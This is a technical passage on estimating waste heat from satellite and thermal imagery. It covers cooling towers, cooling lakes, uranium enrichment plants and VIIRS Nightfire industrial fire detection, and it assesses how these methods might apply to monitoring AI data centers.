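Suppose a cell has an opening 5 m in radius and blows out air at 6 m per second, as at the gas plant. That is about 470 cubic meters of air per second, containing roughly 530 kg of dry air. If the outside air is at 15 °C and 60 percent relative humidity, its enthalpy is about 31 kilojoules per kilogram, while that of saturated exhaust at 28 °C is about 90. The cell therefore rejects 530 × 59 kilojoules per second, or about 31 MW, and twelve such cells reject about 375 MW. Roughly three quarters of the heat leaves as vapor, so a calculation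 from the air's temperature alone would miss most of it.

To do this from a distance, an observer has to measure or assume several quantities. The last column of this table shows how an error in each one affects the example above.

| Quantity | Where an observer could get it | Effect on the calculated heat |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the exhaust air | The fan's design rating, or an assumption | A 10 percent error gives a 10 percent error |
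| Radius of the opening | A sharp visible image | An error of 0.25 m gives about 10 percent |
| Number of cells with fans on | Counting plumes or warm openings | Miscounting one cell in twelve gives about 8 percent |
| Exhaust temperature | A thermal image, after correction | An error of 1 °C gives about 8 percent |
| Outside temperature and dew point | Weather stations | An error of 1 °C in either gives about 2 percent |

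The dew point is the temperature at which air becomes saturated if it cools without gaining or losing vapor. The calculation assumes the exhaust is saturated, which is usually close to true when the fan is on.

Airflow is probably the hardest of these to check. The fans at the gas plant all run at one speed with their blades at a fixed angle, so the airflow of a running cell hardly changes. Airflow could vary much more at any site with variable-speed fans, including a data center. A tower with its fans at 70 percent speed would move about 30 percent less air, and an observer who assumed full speed would overestimate the heat by more than 40 percent.

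### Why a thermal image gives the wrong exhaust temperature

Exhaust temperature is the only quantity in the table that changes directly with load. An infrared camera can only measure it indirectly, because air is nearly transparent to most thermal infrared. Carl Salvaggio, who led the RIT work, said in RIT's *Remote Technology Sees Through Ice, Snow and Hot Air* that "you can't see hot air". A camera pointed at the opening records the fan blades, the supports and the motor, and the analyst has to infer the air temperature from them.

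The reading differs from the true value for several reasons. The fan blades do not radiate perfectly, and they reflect some of the sky, which is much colder than the tower. The plume and the atmosphere absorb part of the radiation from inside the tower and add their own. From the side, the shroud (the cylinder around the fan) hides part of the opening. The depth of the opening helps, because radiation that reflects several times off warm walls comes out close to what a perfect emitter would give off. Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2007) modeled this cavity effect in *Radiometric modeling of cavernous targets* and compared their predictions with infrared images of a working tower at Savannah River, taken from a helicopter.

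*Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2009) derives the correction by simulation. It uses a three-dimensional tower model to calculate what a camera would record for many combinations of tower temperature, fan material, sky temperature, weather, viewing angle and plume thickness, and reports corrections of about 1 to 9 °C. In the worked example above, a reading 5 °C too low would reduce the calculated heat by about 35 percent, and a reading 9 °C too low by about 60 percent. An uncorrected thermal image can therefore be nearly useless for estimating heat, although it may still show which cells are running.

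The Savannah River software uses a formula with seven inputs that condenses 32,400 of these simulated combinations. Aleman and Garrett give sample values for a humid day at about 23 °C, with a fan emissivity of 0.90 and a camera looking down at 29 degrees from vertical. With their coefficients, the camera reads about 1.8 °C too low over an area that includes the fan blades and 0.8 °C too low over the gaps between them. If the fan's emissivity were 0.80 instead, the first error would grow by 1.1 °C, enough to change the calculated heat by 8 or 9 percent. Emissivity depends on what the blades are made of and how dirty they are, which an outsider is unlikely to know.

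The sample values are for a camera about 107 m above the tower, with pixels 13 cm wide. An opening 10 m across would cover thousands of these pixels but only about six of HotSat-2's 3.5 m pixels, and several of those would include part of the shroud or deck. If the camera cannot resolve the opening, the software compares the average temperature of the opening, shroud and deck with a model's prediction for all three. Beyond about 45 degrees from vertical, the shroud typically hides the opening completely. Aleman and Garrett warn that an estimate from the deck and shroud alone is much more uncertain.

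Once it has a corrected temperature, the software guesses the temperature of the incoming water, calculates how the tower would cool that water in the day's weather, and adjusts the guess until the predicted exhaust temperature matches the measured one. The researchers tested the tower model separately, using operating data from the site and no thermal images. For one cell with its fan on, the measured drop in water temperature averaged 3.18 °C and the calculated drop 3.17 °C, with an RMSE of 0.75 °C, or about 24 percent of the average drop. Heat is proportional to this drop, so the same percentage error applies to heat. With the fan off, the measured drop averaged only 0.81 °C and the RMSE was 0.72 °C, so a single estimate carried almost no information about the load. A second tower gave similar results. Errors in the thermal images and the assumed flows would add to the RMSE.

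### Estimating heat from the size of a plume

Analysts can also estimate the exhaust temperature from the visible plume. Warmer saturated exhaust contains more vapor and must mix with more outside air before all its droplets evaporate, so in the same weather a larger plume indicates more waste heat. Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images*, tested this method at the gas plant mentioned above, in the southeastern United States. The plant generates 500 to 900 MW of electricity and rejects 400 to 700 MW of heat through a twelve-cell cooling tower.

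The researchers placed eight cameras around the tower and took thousands of simultaneous pictures. Software trained on hand-marked photographs outlined the plume in each picture. Space carving then combined the eight outlines into a volume by starting with a block of space divided into small cubes and removing every cube that any camera showed to be outside the plume. Connal (2024), in *Methodology for Volumetric Estimation of Condensed Water Vapor Plumes*, explains that the team needed this technique because three-dimensional models are usually built by matching distinctive points on a surface across photographs, and a plume has few such points and keeps changing shape.

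This produced 289 plume volumes. For each one, the researchers followed the same procedure:

1. Assume an exhaust temperature and calculate the heat from the heat balance, treating the exhaust as saturated.
2. Simulate the plume upward from the tower in steps of 10 cm, calculating how much outside air it draws in and how much vapor condenses or evaporates.
3. Compare the simulated volume with the measured one.
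4. Raise the exhaust temperature and repeat until the simulated plume is as large as the measured one, then read off the heat.

The plume simulation is one-dimensional, so it tracks averages across the plume rather than individual swirls. This makes it fast, but it needs coefficients for how quickly the plume draws in outside air, and published values for one of them range from 0.3 to 2.0. The researchers also had to account for neighboring plumes shielding each other from dry air. Without this adjustment, the calculated heat averaged 84 percent of the measured heat instead of 91 percent.

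With weather data from eleven regional airports, the calculated heat averaged 343 MW over the 289 cases, compared with a measured 378 MW. The abstract gives an average error of 6 to 12 percent, depending on the weather data, but the paper's results show a wider range for different choices of airport. The average was 2 percent too low with the six urban or military airports (6 percent before a correction for plume outlines that were too tight) and 21 percent too low with the five rural ones.

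The researchers consider the six-airport average the best weather data, but they do not know why the two groups differ. The main evidence for preferring those six is that using them gave nearly the right answer. An analyst without the plant's records would not have had that evidence, so 20 percent may be a fairer estimate of the error in a long-run average than 2 percent.

The calculated heat depends strongly on the dew-point depression, the gap between the air temperature and the dew point, which determines how fast droplets evaporate. An error of 1 °C in the average depression changes the calculated heat by 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent when the calculation starts from a known exhaust temperature. Weather also strongly affects the plume volumes, which ranged from about 1,300 cubic meters to more than 2.2 million, even though the plant's usual heat output varies by less than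 a factor of two.

Estimates from single images were poor. Their average absolute error was 103 MW, or 27 percent of the average heat, and their correlation with measured heat was 0.60. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels* (Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont, 2024), a follow-up on the same plant, fitted a line to the 289 pairs of calculated and measured heat. The fit implies that when calculated heat was 100 MW higher, measured heat was only about 30 MW higher on average, and that the calculated values were spread about twice as widely as the measured ones. With errors of that size, always guessing the plant's true average would have been more accurate than using the estimate from each image, although an outside observer wouldn't know that average.

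Averaging over many cases reduced the error considerably. In random draws from the 289 cases, the average error was 4.5 percent for groups of 50 and 2.4 percent for the whole set. But every draw used the same site and weather stations, so these figures leave out any bias from choosing the wrong stations or coefficients.

In the follow-up paper, the researchers also tried to improve the individual estimates. They ran 867,000 simulations to find better coefficients for the plume model, but saw no appreciable gain and concluded that the errors more likely came from the weather data and the simplified physics. They then trained small neural networks on the plume volumes, weather, operating data and the output of the physical model. The networks explained more than 95 percent of the variation in heat in cases held out from training, compared with 36 percent for the physical model alone.

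That result is weaker evidence for remote sensing than it looks. The networks used operating data from inside the plant, and the held-out cases came from the same tower. The simulation inputs include the exhaust temperature, which nearly determines the heat at a fixed fan speed if the weather and the number of running fans are known. A network with that measurement could estimate the heat with little information from the plume. The researchers say the approach needs testing at other sites.

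### Comparison with trained models

The 103 MW error is about 15 percent of the tower's top heat output of 700 MW. The WattTime and TransitionZero models had an RMSE of 0.20 to 0.22 of capacity on single images of natural-draft towers. Since an RMSE normally exceeds the average absolute error, the two approaches seem to be about equally accurate for a single image. However, the physical method had an easier test because it covered one plant that was running in every image, and the researchers knew the tower's dimensions and how many fans were on.

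The physical method's averages were off by 2 to 21 percent at the one site where it was tested. The trained models' 30-day averages had an RMSE of 15 percent of capacity at plants like those in their training set and 20 percent at others. These figures are not strictly comparable, and results from one site cannot show how the physical method's error varies from plant to plant.

A heat balance does not pull the estimate for a busy plant toward an average, which helps when judging whether a site is running near its maximum. But an error in the assumed airflow raises or lowers every estimate for that site by the same proportion, so the method is better at measuring relative changes in heat output, such as a rise of a third, than output in megawatts.

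Field studies at Plant Vogtle, a nuclear station in Georgia with two natural-draft towers, offer some support for tracking changes at a single site. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* (2000) reports that as one reactor shut down, infrared images clearly showed the plume's peak temperature falling with the power, in agreement with an energy balance for the tower. Absolute measurements went less well. Plume volumes measured with camcorders at three angles were typically 20 to 30 percent larger than the simulated volumes, and one was twice as large. The simulations also agreed less well with measurements when plumes were small or the wind was gusty.

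### Cooling lakes

Some plants discharge warm water into an artificial lake instead of a tower. Heat leaves through the lake's surface by evaporation, direct warming of the air and infrared radiation. An analyst with local weather data and a calibrated map of surface temperature can calculate all three with standard formulas and add them up over the lake.

The US Department of Energy tested satellite imaging of cooling systems with its Multispectral Thermal Imager, an experimental satellite with 20 m pixels in the thermal infrared. Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* describes its use at five nuclear plants, two of them with cooling lakes. About two years of passes produced only 10 to 33 good images, about one every three to ten weeks. Savannah River researchers used computer simulations of the water's movement to help interpret the images, and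 Garrett suggests that simulations could also fill the gaps between them. A simulation can track the effect of changing wind between two images, but it cannot reflect a change in the plant's output unless someone enters that output.

Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues (2007), in *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery*, tried a method that needs no calibrated temperatures. As a warm lake cools at the surface, cool water sinks and warmer water rises in a changing pattern of small cells. The faster the lake loses heat, the larger the temperature differences between cells. In earlier experiments in a tank 1 m long, the heat flux (the rate of heat loss per square meter) rose in proportion to the standard deviation of the surface temperature.

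The researchers tested this at two power plants:

| | H. B. Robinson, South Carolina | Comanche Peak, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Waste heat discharged | About 1,800 MW | About 4,500 MW |
| Lake area | 9.2 km² | 13.3 km² |
| Thermal images from a boat | 515 | 660 |
| Correlation with heat flux | 0.89 | 0.77 |

They filtered the images to remove camera noise and large-scale temperature gradients, adjusted them for the height of the camera, and corrected for wind, which breaks up the larger cells. The combined data gave a nearly straight line,

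heat flux ≈ 2,320 × σ − 68 watts per square meter,

where σ is the corrected standard deviation in °C. A value of 0.25 °C would therefore mean a flux of about 510 watts per square meter.

The correlations probably overstate the method's accuracy. The heat flux used for comparison was calculated from water temperature, humidity and wind at the lake, and the wind correction also uses wind speed. At Robinson, this correction raised the share of variation explained from 34 to 79 percent, but some of that gain may come from using wind in both the estimate and the flux it was compared with. The researchers had also fitted the correction to the Robinson data, so Comanche Peak, where the share explained was 59 percent, is the better test.

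The height adjustment suggests that the method will not work from orbit with present instruments. The researchers photographed one part of Lake Robinson from several heights. The curve they fitted to σ falls from about 0.06 °C at 30 m to about 0.04 °C at 150 m, because a more distant camera blurs the smaller cells together. A satellite pixel several meters wide would probably average out most of the pattern.

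Even a perfect measurement of a lake's heat loss would include heat that did not come from the plant. Robinson's 1,800 MW spread over its cooling lake comes to about 200 watts per square meter, and sunlight averaged over a summer day delivers a similar amount. The analyst has to subtract the heat that an unheated lake would have lost in the same weather.

Lakes respond slowly to heat, which makes them useful for estimating a plant's average load. If the plant's heat mixed through the top 3 m of Lake Robinson, a day of discharge would warm that layer by only about 1.3 °C. The lake's temperature therefore reflects the plant's output over several days rather than at the moment a satellite passes, so one image of a lake might reveal more about a week of operation than one image of a tower.

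### What the researchers could do on site

These results came from sites the researchers had access to. Savannah River's teams measured three towers on their own site. At the five nuclear plants, they had the operators' permission and help to measure water temperatures and the air temperature and humidity in the cooling tower. They used these measurements to calibrate the satellite images. The lake study used helicopters, a camera on a boat and a floating weather station. At the gas plant, the researchers had fan and water data from the operator and cameras on all sides of the tower.

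A distant observer would have to replace nearly all of this with assumptions. The main exception is the weather data in the 2023 study. The researchers used public airport data because a nearby forest distorted the readings from the plant's own weather station. A foreign analyst could do the same in a country with similar coverage. Good coverage matters because an average error of 2 °C in the dew-point depression would by itself shift the estimated heat by about a third.

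Plume volume is harder to obtain because space carving needs simultaneous views from many sides, and a satellite normally provides one view per pass. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* concluded that estimating volume from the experimental satellite would require a large, stable plume, two views in visible light and the plume's shadow on the ground.

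## Thermal images of uranium enrichment plants

In the late 1990s, arms-control researchers faced a problem similar to monitoring data centers. Governments were discussing a fissile material cutoff treaty (FMCT), which would have banned the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Many old plants would have closed, and the other parties would have wanted to know that they stayed closed. On-site inspections could have confirmed this, but the nuclear-armed states might have refused them at sites where they also did secret work, so *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Zhang, 2000) proposed commercial satellites as a less intrusive check.

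Gaseous-diffusion plants were the best candidates for thermal imaging. They concentrate uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, by using compressors to force uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly more often, so each barrier raises their share by a tiny amount, and a plant repeats the step thousands of times. Compressing the gas turns more than 90 percent of the electricity into heat, which leaves mainly through cooling towers or into a river or lake.

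The Portsmouth plant in Ohio had about 4,000 of these stages in three buildings of 11 to 13 hectares each. *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) puts the plant's power demand at 2,260 MW at full capacity and about 1,000 MW in typical use. The typical figure works out to 2.6 kilowatts per square meter of building. A data center that drew 100 MW in a four-hectare building would have almost the same power density.

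### How process heat warms a roof

At atmospheric pressure, uranium hexafluoride turns solid below about 57 °C, so operators typically kept the process gas above 70 °C. In US plants the compressors stood on the upper floor, directly under the roof. Fans drew outside air through the ground floor, up past the machinery and out through roof vents, but the air near the ceiling stayed hot. In *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (2001), Bernstein assumed this air was at 60 °C after talking to Portsmouth officials. A published figure for the French plant at Tricastin was 80 °C.

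Bernstein then calculated how warm the roof would get by setting the heat that conducts up through it equal to the heat that its outer surface loses:

K/d × (T_in − T_roof) = C × (T_roof − T_air) + εσ × (T_roof⁴ − T_air⁴).

Here K is the roof's conductivity, d is its thickness, and C is the rate at which still air carries heat away. The last term is the net loss by infrared radiation, where ε is the emissivity, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and temperatures are in kelvin. With Bernstein's values, K/d is 5 watts per square meter per degree and C is 10, and radiation adds roughly another 5. The roof is therefore warmer than the outside air by about a quarter, 5/(5 + 10 + 5), of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. It is about 14 °C warmer than the air when it is 4 °C outside, but only 6 °C warmer when it is 35 °C outside.

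On the colder day, about 210 watts pass through each square meter of roof, which adds up to 8 percent of the plant's typical power. The rest leaves through the cooling towers and vents. The roof's temperature depends on the temperature of the air beneath it, and only indirectly on how much power the compressors draw. Because operators had to keep the gas hot at any load, we would expect a warm roof to be a fairly reliable sign that a plant was running, but a poor measure of how hard it was running.

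### Mixed pixels

Both studies used images from Landsat-5, whose thermal pixels were 120 m wide. A pixel records the average radiation from everything inside it. If a warm roof fills a fraction f of the pixel and the rest is ground with the same emissivity, the pixel's apparent temperature rises, as Zhang and von Hippel derive, by about

f × (T_roof − T_ground).

Landsat-5 could distinguish temperature differences of about 0.5 to 1 °C. It could therefore detect a roof if the roof's area times its temperature rise exceeded the pixel's area times that difference, or 7,000 to 14,000 square meter-degrees. For a Portsmouth building of 120,000 square meters with a roof 14 °C warmer than the ground, the product is about 1.7 million, more than a hundred times the minimum.

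China's Lanzhou diffusion plant was harder to observe because its building was about 600 m long but only 60 m wide, which would have made the signal in each pixel two to four times weaker than at Portsmouth. The building did not stand out in a Landsat-5 thermal image from February 3, 1989, and Zhang and von Hippel could not tell whether the plant was idle or its signal was too faint to detect. A roof as warm as Portsmouth's should have raised the pixel temperatures by 3.5 to 7 °C in calm weather but perhaps by only 1 or 2 °C in a strong wind.

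A sharper image of Lanzhou, taken in February 2000 with 1 m pixels, was more informative. It showed no vapor above the enrichment plant's sixteen cooling towers, though a coal-fired plant in the same image seemed to have plumes. The weather was evidently cold or damp enough for plumes to form, so their absence above the cooling towers was good evidence that the enrichment plant was idle.

A difference in emissivity can also look like a difference in temperature. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that a roof whose emissivity differs from the ground's by 1.3 percent will appear 1 °C warmer or colder than ground at the same temperature. To tell the two apart, they suggest comparing images from a calm day and a windy day. Wind cools a warm roof toward the air temperature, which shrinks a real temperature difference but mostly leaves the effect of emissivity unchanged.

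### Two images of Portsmouth

Bernstein searched archived Landsat images from 1988 to 1998 and found about 200 of Portsmouth. After he rejected cloudy or corrupted images and those he could not preview, 50 remained, about five a year. He analyzed two, both taken at about 9:45 a.m. When the first was taken, in February 1991, the plant was making highly enriched uranium. By the second, in March 1994, it had switched to low-enriched uranium for power stations, and 85 to 90 percent of the stages in building 326, which had done the final enrichment, were shut down.

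For each building, Bernstein averaged a central patch of the roof, away from the edges, and subtracted the average temperature of the whole scene.

| | February 16, 1991 | March 12, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Breeze, scene average −7.7 °C | Calm, scene average 4.4 °C |
| Building 333 | 11.8 °C warmer than the scene | 21.7 °C warmer |
| Building 330 | 11.6 °C warmer | 19.7 °C warmer |
| Building 326 | 11.1 °C warmer | 17.7 °C warmer |

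The random error on each roof temperature was 0.7 °C or less, and all three buildings were obviously warm in both images. Bernstein concluded that in clear weather, through most of the year, thermal images can "very likely" show that a large diffusion plant is operating. He thought the method was too weak to verify a treaty on its own. An operator could disguise a change by adding heat sources, changing the insulation or altering the roof's emissivity. But images cost a few hundred dollars each and could help inspectors decide when to visit.

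The evidence for "most of the year" is limited. Both images date from late winter, when the heat balance predicts a strong signal. For summer, Bernstein relied on the calculated minimum of 5 or 6 °C and had no image to test it.

### Sun, wind and the missing idle plant

Sunlight warms a roof whether or not anything is running beneath it. Bernstein estimated that the sun could warm a roof by 10 to 15 °C, as much as the process heat does on most days. For the 1994 image, he assumed that the roof absorbed a quarter of the sunlight, which accounts for about 5 °C, and predicted a roof temperature of 23 °C, within the 22 to 26 °C range in the image. He called the agreement fortuitous because nobody had measured how much sunlight the roof absorbed. If it absorbed 70 percent, which is plausible for a dark roof, the sun would account for about 12 °C in the same heat balance.

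Wind makes warm roofs harder to detect. By Zhang and von Hippel's figures, a roof sheds heat about three times as fast in a wind of 6 m per second as in still air, which cuts its temperature rise to about a third. Wind probably explains why the signal was weaker in 1991 than in 1994, even though the air was 16 or 17 °C colder, which should have made the roofs stand out more. Bernstein would discard images taken in windy conditions, and he notes that analysts can judge the wind from the cooling towers' steam.

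The most serious gap is that neither image shows Portsmouth shut down. Bernstein acknowledges that even an idle building would be much warmer than its surroundings on a sunny morning, because a hollow building cannot pass heat into the ground as soil does. His images therefore show that a running plant looks warm, but not how much cooler an idle one would look. The calm-day test does not help here, because wind cools a sun-warmed roof just as it cools one heated from inside.

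A good control would be a nearby unheated building with a similar roof. Sun and wind would affect it and the process building alike, so any difference between them would come from the process heat. In his visible-light images of Portsmouth, Bernstein points out some large buildings with no process equipment, but he compares the process buildings only with the whole scene and with each other.

Another way to remove the sun's effect is to take images at night, when a sun-heated roof cools but one heated from inside stays warm. The US Department of Energy had already taken day and night images of Paducah, its diffusion plant in Kentucky. Remote Sensing Laboratory's *A Multispectral Scanner Survey of the United States Department of Energy's Paducah* (1991) describes how an aircraft at about 900 m scanned the plant on the morning of May 31, 1990, and again between about 2 and 3 a.m. the next day,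 with pixels a little over 2 m wide. The researchers marked areas whose temperature had changed unusually between day and night and thought these differences were "probably related to the operation of the plant". However, the survey was for environmental monitoring, and nobody had compared its results with observations on the ground.

An analyst could still make the missing comparison at Paducah, using Landsat images of the same roofs, in the same season and weather, from before and after the plant closed. The plant ran until 2013, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, Kentucky*.

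### Whether the roof reveals the level of output

Building 326 offers the closest thing to a test of roof temperature against power. Most of its stages were running in 1991, and about a tenth of those were running in 1994. Its roof was 0.6 °C cooler than that of building 333 in 1991 and 4.0 °C cooler in 1994, while activity in building 333 changed little. The gap grew as expected, but Bernstein would not draw a firm conclusion from it. Blurring of the image at the building's edges could account for about 2 °C of the difference, and a 5 percent change in one roof's emissivity could account for another 2 or 3 °C.

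Another reason for doubt is that the temperature difference between buildings 333 and 330 also grew, from 0.2 to 2.0 °C, although the plant still needed both to make low-enriched uranium. Wind may explain part of the increase, because it would have reduced all the temperature differences in 1991.

Even if the whole 4 °C were real, it would be a small response to a very large change. If the sun contributed 5 °C in 1994 and process heat supplied the rest in proportion to the number of running stages, the roof would have been only 6 or 7 °C above the scene average, but it measured 17.7 °C. Warm air from other equipment, or the heaters that kept the gas in the pipes from freezing, may have kept the building hot, and the sun may also have contributed more than 5 °C. An analyst who estimated load from roof temperature would have put building 326 at roughly four fifths of its neighbor's load.

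Bernstein also considered it impossible, at virtually any resolution, to detect subtler changes such as a rearrangement of the stages inside one building. Zhang argued that satellite images are less useful for plants that run openly, because a plant producing uranium for weapons can look much like one producing it for power stations. Portsmouth made weapons-grade uranium in 1991 and reactor fuel in 1994, but without the plant's records, an analyst could not have told from the two thermal images which was which. It is similarly difficult to distinguish a data center that trains AI models from one that answers users' queries.

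### Later use in China and North Korea

Analysts have since applied the method to plants whose operators publish nothing. In *The Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant is hot!* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015), Catherine Dill used Landsat 8 to examine a Chinese diffusion plant whose status was uncertain. Two long halls were warmer than their surroundings, and she judged that the plant was probably still operating, which local press accounts also suggested. She did not determine how hot the halls were. Here too, it is hard to rule out sunlight as the source of the warmth without a night image or an image of the plant when idle.

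At North Korea's Yongbyon complex, 38 North's *Checks and Balances* (2016) compared thermal images from the same month in successive years, which reduces the effect of the sun and season. The building where North Korea extracts plutonium from spent fuel had a much stronger heat pattern in March 2016 than in March 2015, and other satellite images also suggested a new round of extraction that spring. But the thermal images also gave false signals. Dark roofs warmed in late spring 2015 with no sign of operation, and the 2016 pattern was still strong in August, when the work had probably finished. The analysis also describes the building in 2015 as "30 percent warmer" than its surroundings, which has no clear meaning in Celsius.

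Yongbyon's enrichment plant is a harder test because it has centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning the gas and use roughly a tenth as much electricity as diffusion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined monthly Landsat 8 and 9 images of the plant from January 2022 to March 2024. Its *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* reports a strong thermal pattern in only 12 months and a weak or indistinguishable one in 14, even though a UN panel of experts had judged the plant to be in continuous operation from at least February 2022 to February 2024.

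All eight of the December, January and February images fall in the weak group. If process heat caused the pattern, it should have been clearest in winter, when the gap between indoor and outdoor temperatures is widest. The strong months run from March to November, which fits sunlight heating dark roofs. On three of the strong dates, CSIS also found a thermal pattern over farm fields beside the river. The panel's judgment is itself an outside assessment, so production might in principle have stopped in the months without a signal, but stoppages every winter seem a less likely explanation than the sun.

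### What carries over to a data center

The mixed-pixel calculation applies to any building, as do the effects of sun, wind and emissivity. Comparing a roof with earlier images of it or with a nearby unheated building would be just as useful at a data center, but the main physical cause of the Portsmouth signal would be nearly absent there.

A diffusion plant had to be hot inside, but data center operators try to keep the halls cool, and the cooling system holds the air at about the same temperature whether the chips are busy or idle. Suppose the air under the ceiling is at 30 °C and the air outside is at 10 °C. The outer surface of a roof like Portsmouth's would be about 5 °C warmer than the outside air. If a modern insulated roof conducts a twentieth as much heat, its surface would be only about 0.3 °C warmer. That difference is below Landsat-5's threshold, and a difference in emissivity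 of less than half a percent would have the same effect. If the outside air were also at 30 °C, the roof would be no warmer than the air at any load.

Nearly all of a data center's heat leaves through outdoor equipment such as chillers, fan-driven coolers and cooling towers. Portsmouth's cooling towers also carried most of its heat, and their plumes showed up in the 1991 thermal image as well as the visible one. Analysts of data centers would have to focus on this outdoor equipment, as analysts of plutonium reactors did with natural-draft towers. Temperature studies of data centers face the same weak roof signal as those of enrichment plants.

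Diffusion plants also change slowly. Zhang and von Hippel estimate that a plant producing weapons-grade uranium needs two or three months to reach steady operation, and Bernstein thought five to ten clear images a year were enough to detect a restart. A data center can go from idle to full load within minutes, and at that imaging rate a whole training run could begin and end between two clear images.

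Centrifuge plants may be a closer comparison to data centers, since they use chilled air and release their heat through rooftop radiators or small cooling towers. Zhang and von Hippel report that other researchers found no convincing thermal signature in July 1992 Landsat-5 images of the centrifuge plants at Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany. The Almelo plant covered about one pixel, and Zhang and von Hippel estimate that it released at most about 460 watts per square meter, less than a fifth of Portsmouth's typical power density. A large data center should therefore be easier to detect.

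Researchers for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, tested thermal imaging on a facility at about the scale of a data center. They obtained Landsat-5 images of a 60 MW research reactor at Brookhaven, New York, on one day when it was running and one when it was not. The reactor shed its heat through cooling towers, and the images showed no convincing thermal signature while it was running. Landsat 8 and 9, with 100 m thermal pixels, would probably do only slightly better. HotSat-2, with 3.5 m pixels, could separate cooling equipment from the roof beside it.

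## Furnaces, flares, steam and traffic as signs of production

The Brookhaven reactor's 60 MW of heat probably did not show clearly in Landsat images because its cooling towers released it at close to air temperature. A source of only a few megawatts is easy to detect from orbit if it is hot enough. Steelworks, refineries and cement plants all have such sources, and one satellite program measures them every night.

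### From a glowing pixel to megawatts

The Earth Observation Group at the Colorado School of Mines developed the program, VIIRS Nightfire, in 2012. VIIRS is a weather instrument on several US satellites that pass over after midnight. Its pixels are 742 m wide directly below the satellite and 1.6 km wide at the edge of the scan. Four of its bands, at about 0.8 to 2.2 micrometers, are designed to measure reflected sunlight. At night the ground is black in these bands, so anything brighter than the instrument's noise is almost certainly a hot object.

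*Global Satellite Monitoring of Exothermic Industrial Activity via Infrared Emissions* (2023) describes the group's method. In each of the four bands, the software flags every pixel brighter than the mean plus four standard deviations of the roughly two million pixels recorded in one minute. If the noise follows a normal distribution, it alone would put about 60 pixels over that threshold in each band. The next step requires the same pixel to be detected in at least two bands, which noise will rarely cause.

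The ground also glows in the mid-wave infrared, so the software compares each pixel's brightness at 3.7 and 4.05 micrometers. Ordinary land, sea and cloud fall along a narrow diagonal when the two values are plotted against each other, and a pixel off the diagonal contains something hotter.

The glow of any object follows a Planck curve, which gives its brightness at each wavelength for a given temperature. The software fits two of these curves at once:

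brightness = f × B(T_hot) + g × B(T_ground).

B is the Planck curve, f is the fraction of the pixel that the hot source fills, and g does the same job for the ground. The temperature sets where the hot curve peaks, which in micrometers is 2,898 divided by the temperature in kelvin, and f sets how high it is. Multiplying f by the area of the pixel gives the area of the source. The Stefan–Boltzmann law then gives the radiant heat:

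radiant heat = σ × T_hot⁴ × area, where σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin⁴.

The group most often records a temperature of 1,084 K (811 °C) at metalworks, which are mostly steel mills. Each square meter at that temperature radiates about 78,300 watts. If the fit gives f = 0.0001, the source covers 55 of the pixel's 550,000 square meters and radiates about 4.3 MW.

Overestimating a source's temperature can make its estimated radiant heat too low, even though radiant heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, because the software infers the source's area from the same fit. If the brightness at 1.6 micrometers is right but the fitted temperature is 5 percent too high, the area comes out about a third too small and the radiant heat about 18 percent too low. Fitted temperatures are least stable when a source appears only at 1.6 and 2.2 micrometers, because these wavelengths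 are too close together to determine the shape of the emission curve.

The fit also assumes a single hot temperature, but a steelworks may have a gas flare at 1,800 K and cooling slag at 1,000 K inside one pixel. *VIIRS Nightfire (VNF)* (Elvidge, 2025) describes a newer version that splits the emission into a hot phase and a cooler one.

### Telling factories from fires

Most of the hot pixels that Nightfire detects are burning vegetation. Temperature alone doesn't separate these fires from factories, because steel mills and burning forests are both near 1,100 K. Persistence works better, because a forest might burn for ten nights in eleven years, while a blast furnace glows in the same place for most of that time. For each cell of a global grid, the group calculated the share of cloud-free observations from 2012 to 2022 in which a hot source appeared. It kept cells above 2 percent if their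 average temperature was below 1,300 K, and above 1 percent if it was higher, since few vegetation fires burn that hot.

The group then checked whether the surviving detections formed a tight cluster around one point. This left 20,113 sites in 143 countries, 67 percent of them flares at oil and gas fields. The total depends on the filter, and AIRCAS's *New Dataset Offers Insight to Global Industrial Heat Sources*, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes a separate catalog of 25,544 sites.

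Each Nightfire site has a nightly record going back to 2012. Large changes in these records are convincing, such as the sharp fall in heat output in Yemen in March 2015, when heavy bombing began. Smaller changes need more care because they can reflect changes in detection instead of production. The number of active sites in China rose steeply in December 2017, but the group attributes this to switching on an additional night-time band that picks up dimmer sources. Russian activity seems to dip every May to July, when the summer night is too bright for the method, and Indian activity seems to dip during the monsoon because of cloud.

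### Why a furnace is easier to gauge than a data center

At 1.6 micrometers, a surface at 1,000 °C is about two billion times as bright as one at 40 °C. The bands that make Nightfire sensitive therefore record nothing from a data center's cooling equipment.

A data center's equipment glows in the thermal infrared, but so does everything around it. Suppose its outer surfaces cover 10,000 square meters and are at 40 °C, while the ground is at 20 °C. The surfaces radiate about 126 watts per square meter more than the ground, or 1.3 MW in total. Even if the site is shedding 100 MW, most of that heat leaves in the air. Less than 9 square meters of metal at 1,000 °C would radiate as much as the 1.3 MW. Warming the ground in one VIIRS pixel by 1 °C adds about 3 MW, more than twice the data center's contribution. Sharper commercial thermal images dilute the signal much less, but the background still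 varies by several degrees with sun and wind.

Changes in load are also harder to detect at a data center than at a furnace, whose glow disappears when it shuts down. If a data center's fans run at constant speed and its exhaust is 20 °C warmer than the surrounding air at full load, dropping to 80 percent load cools the exhaust by 4 °C, which is less than some of the corrections made to thermal images of cooling towers.

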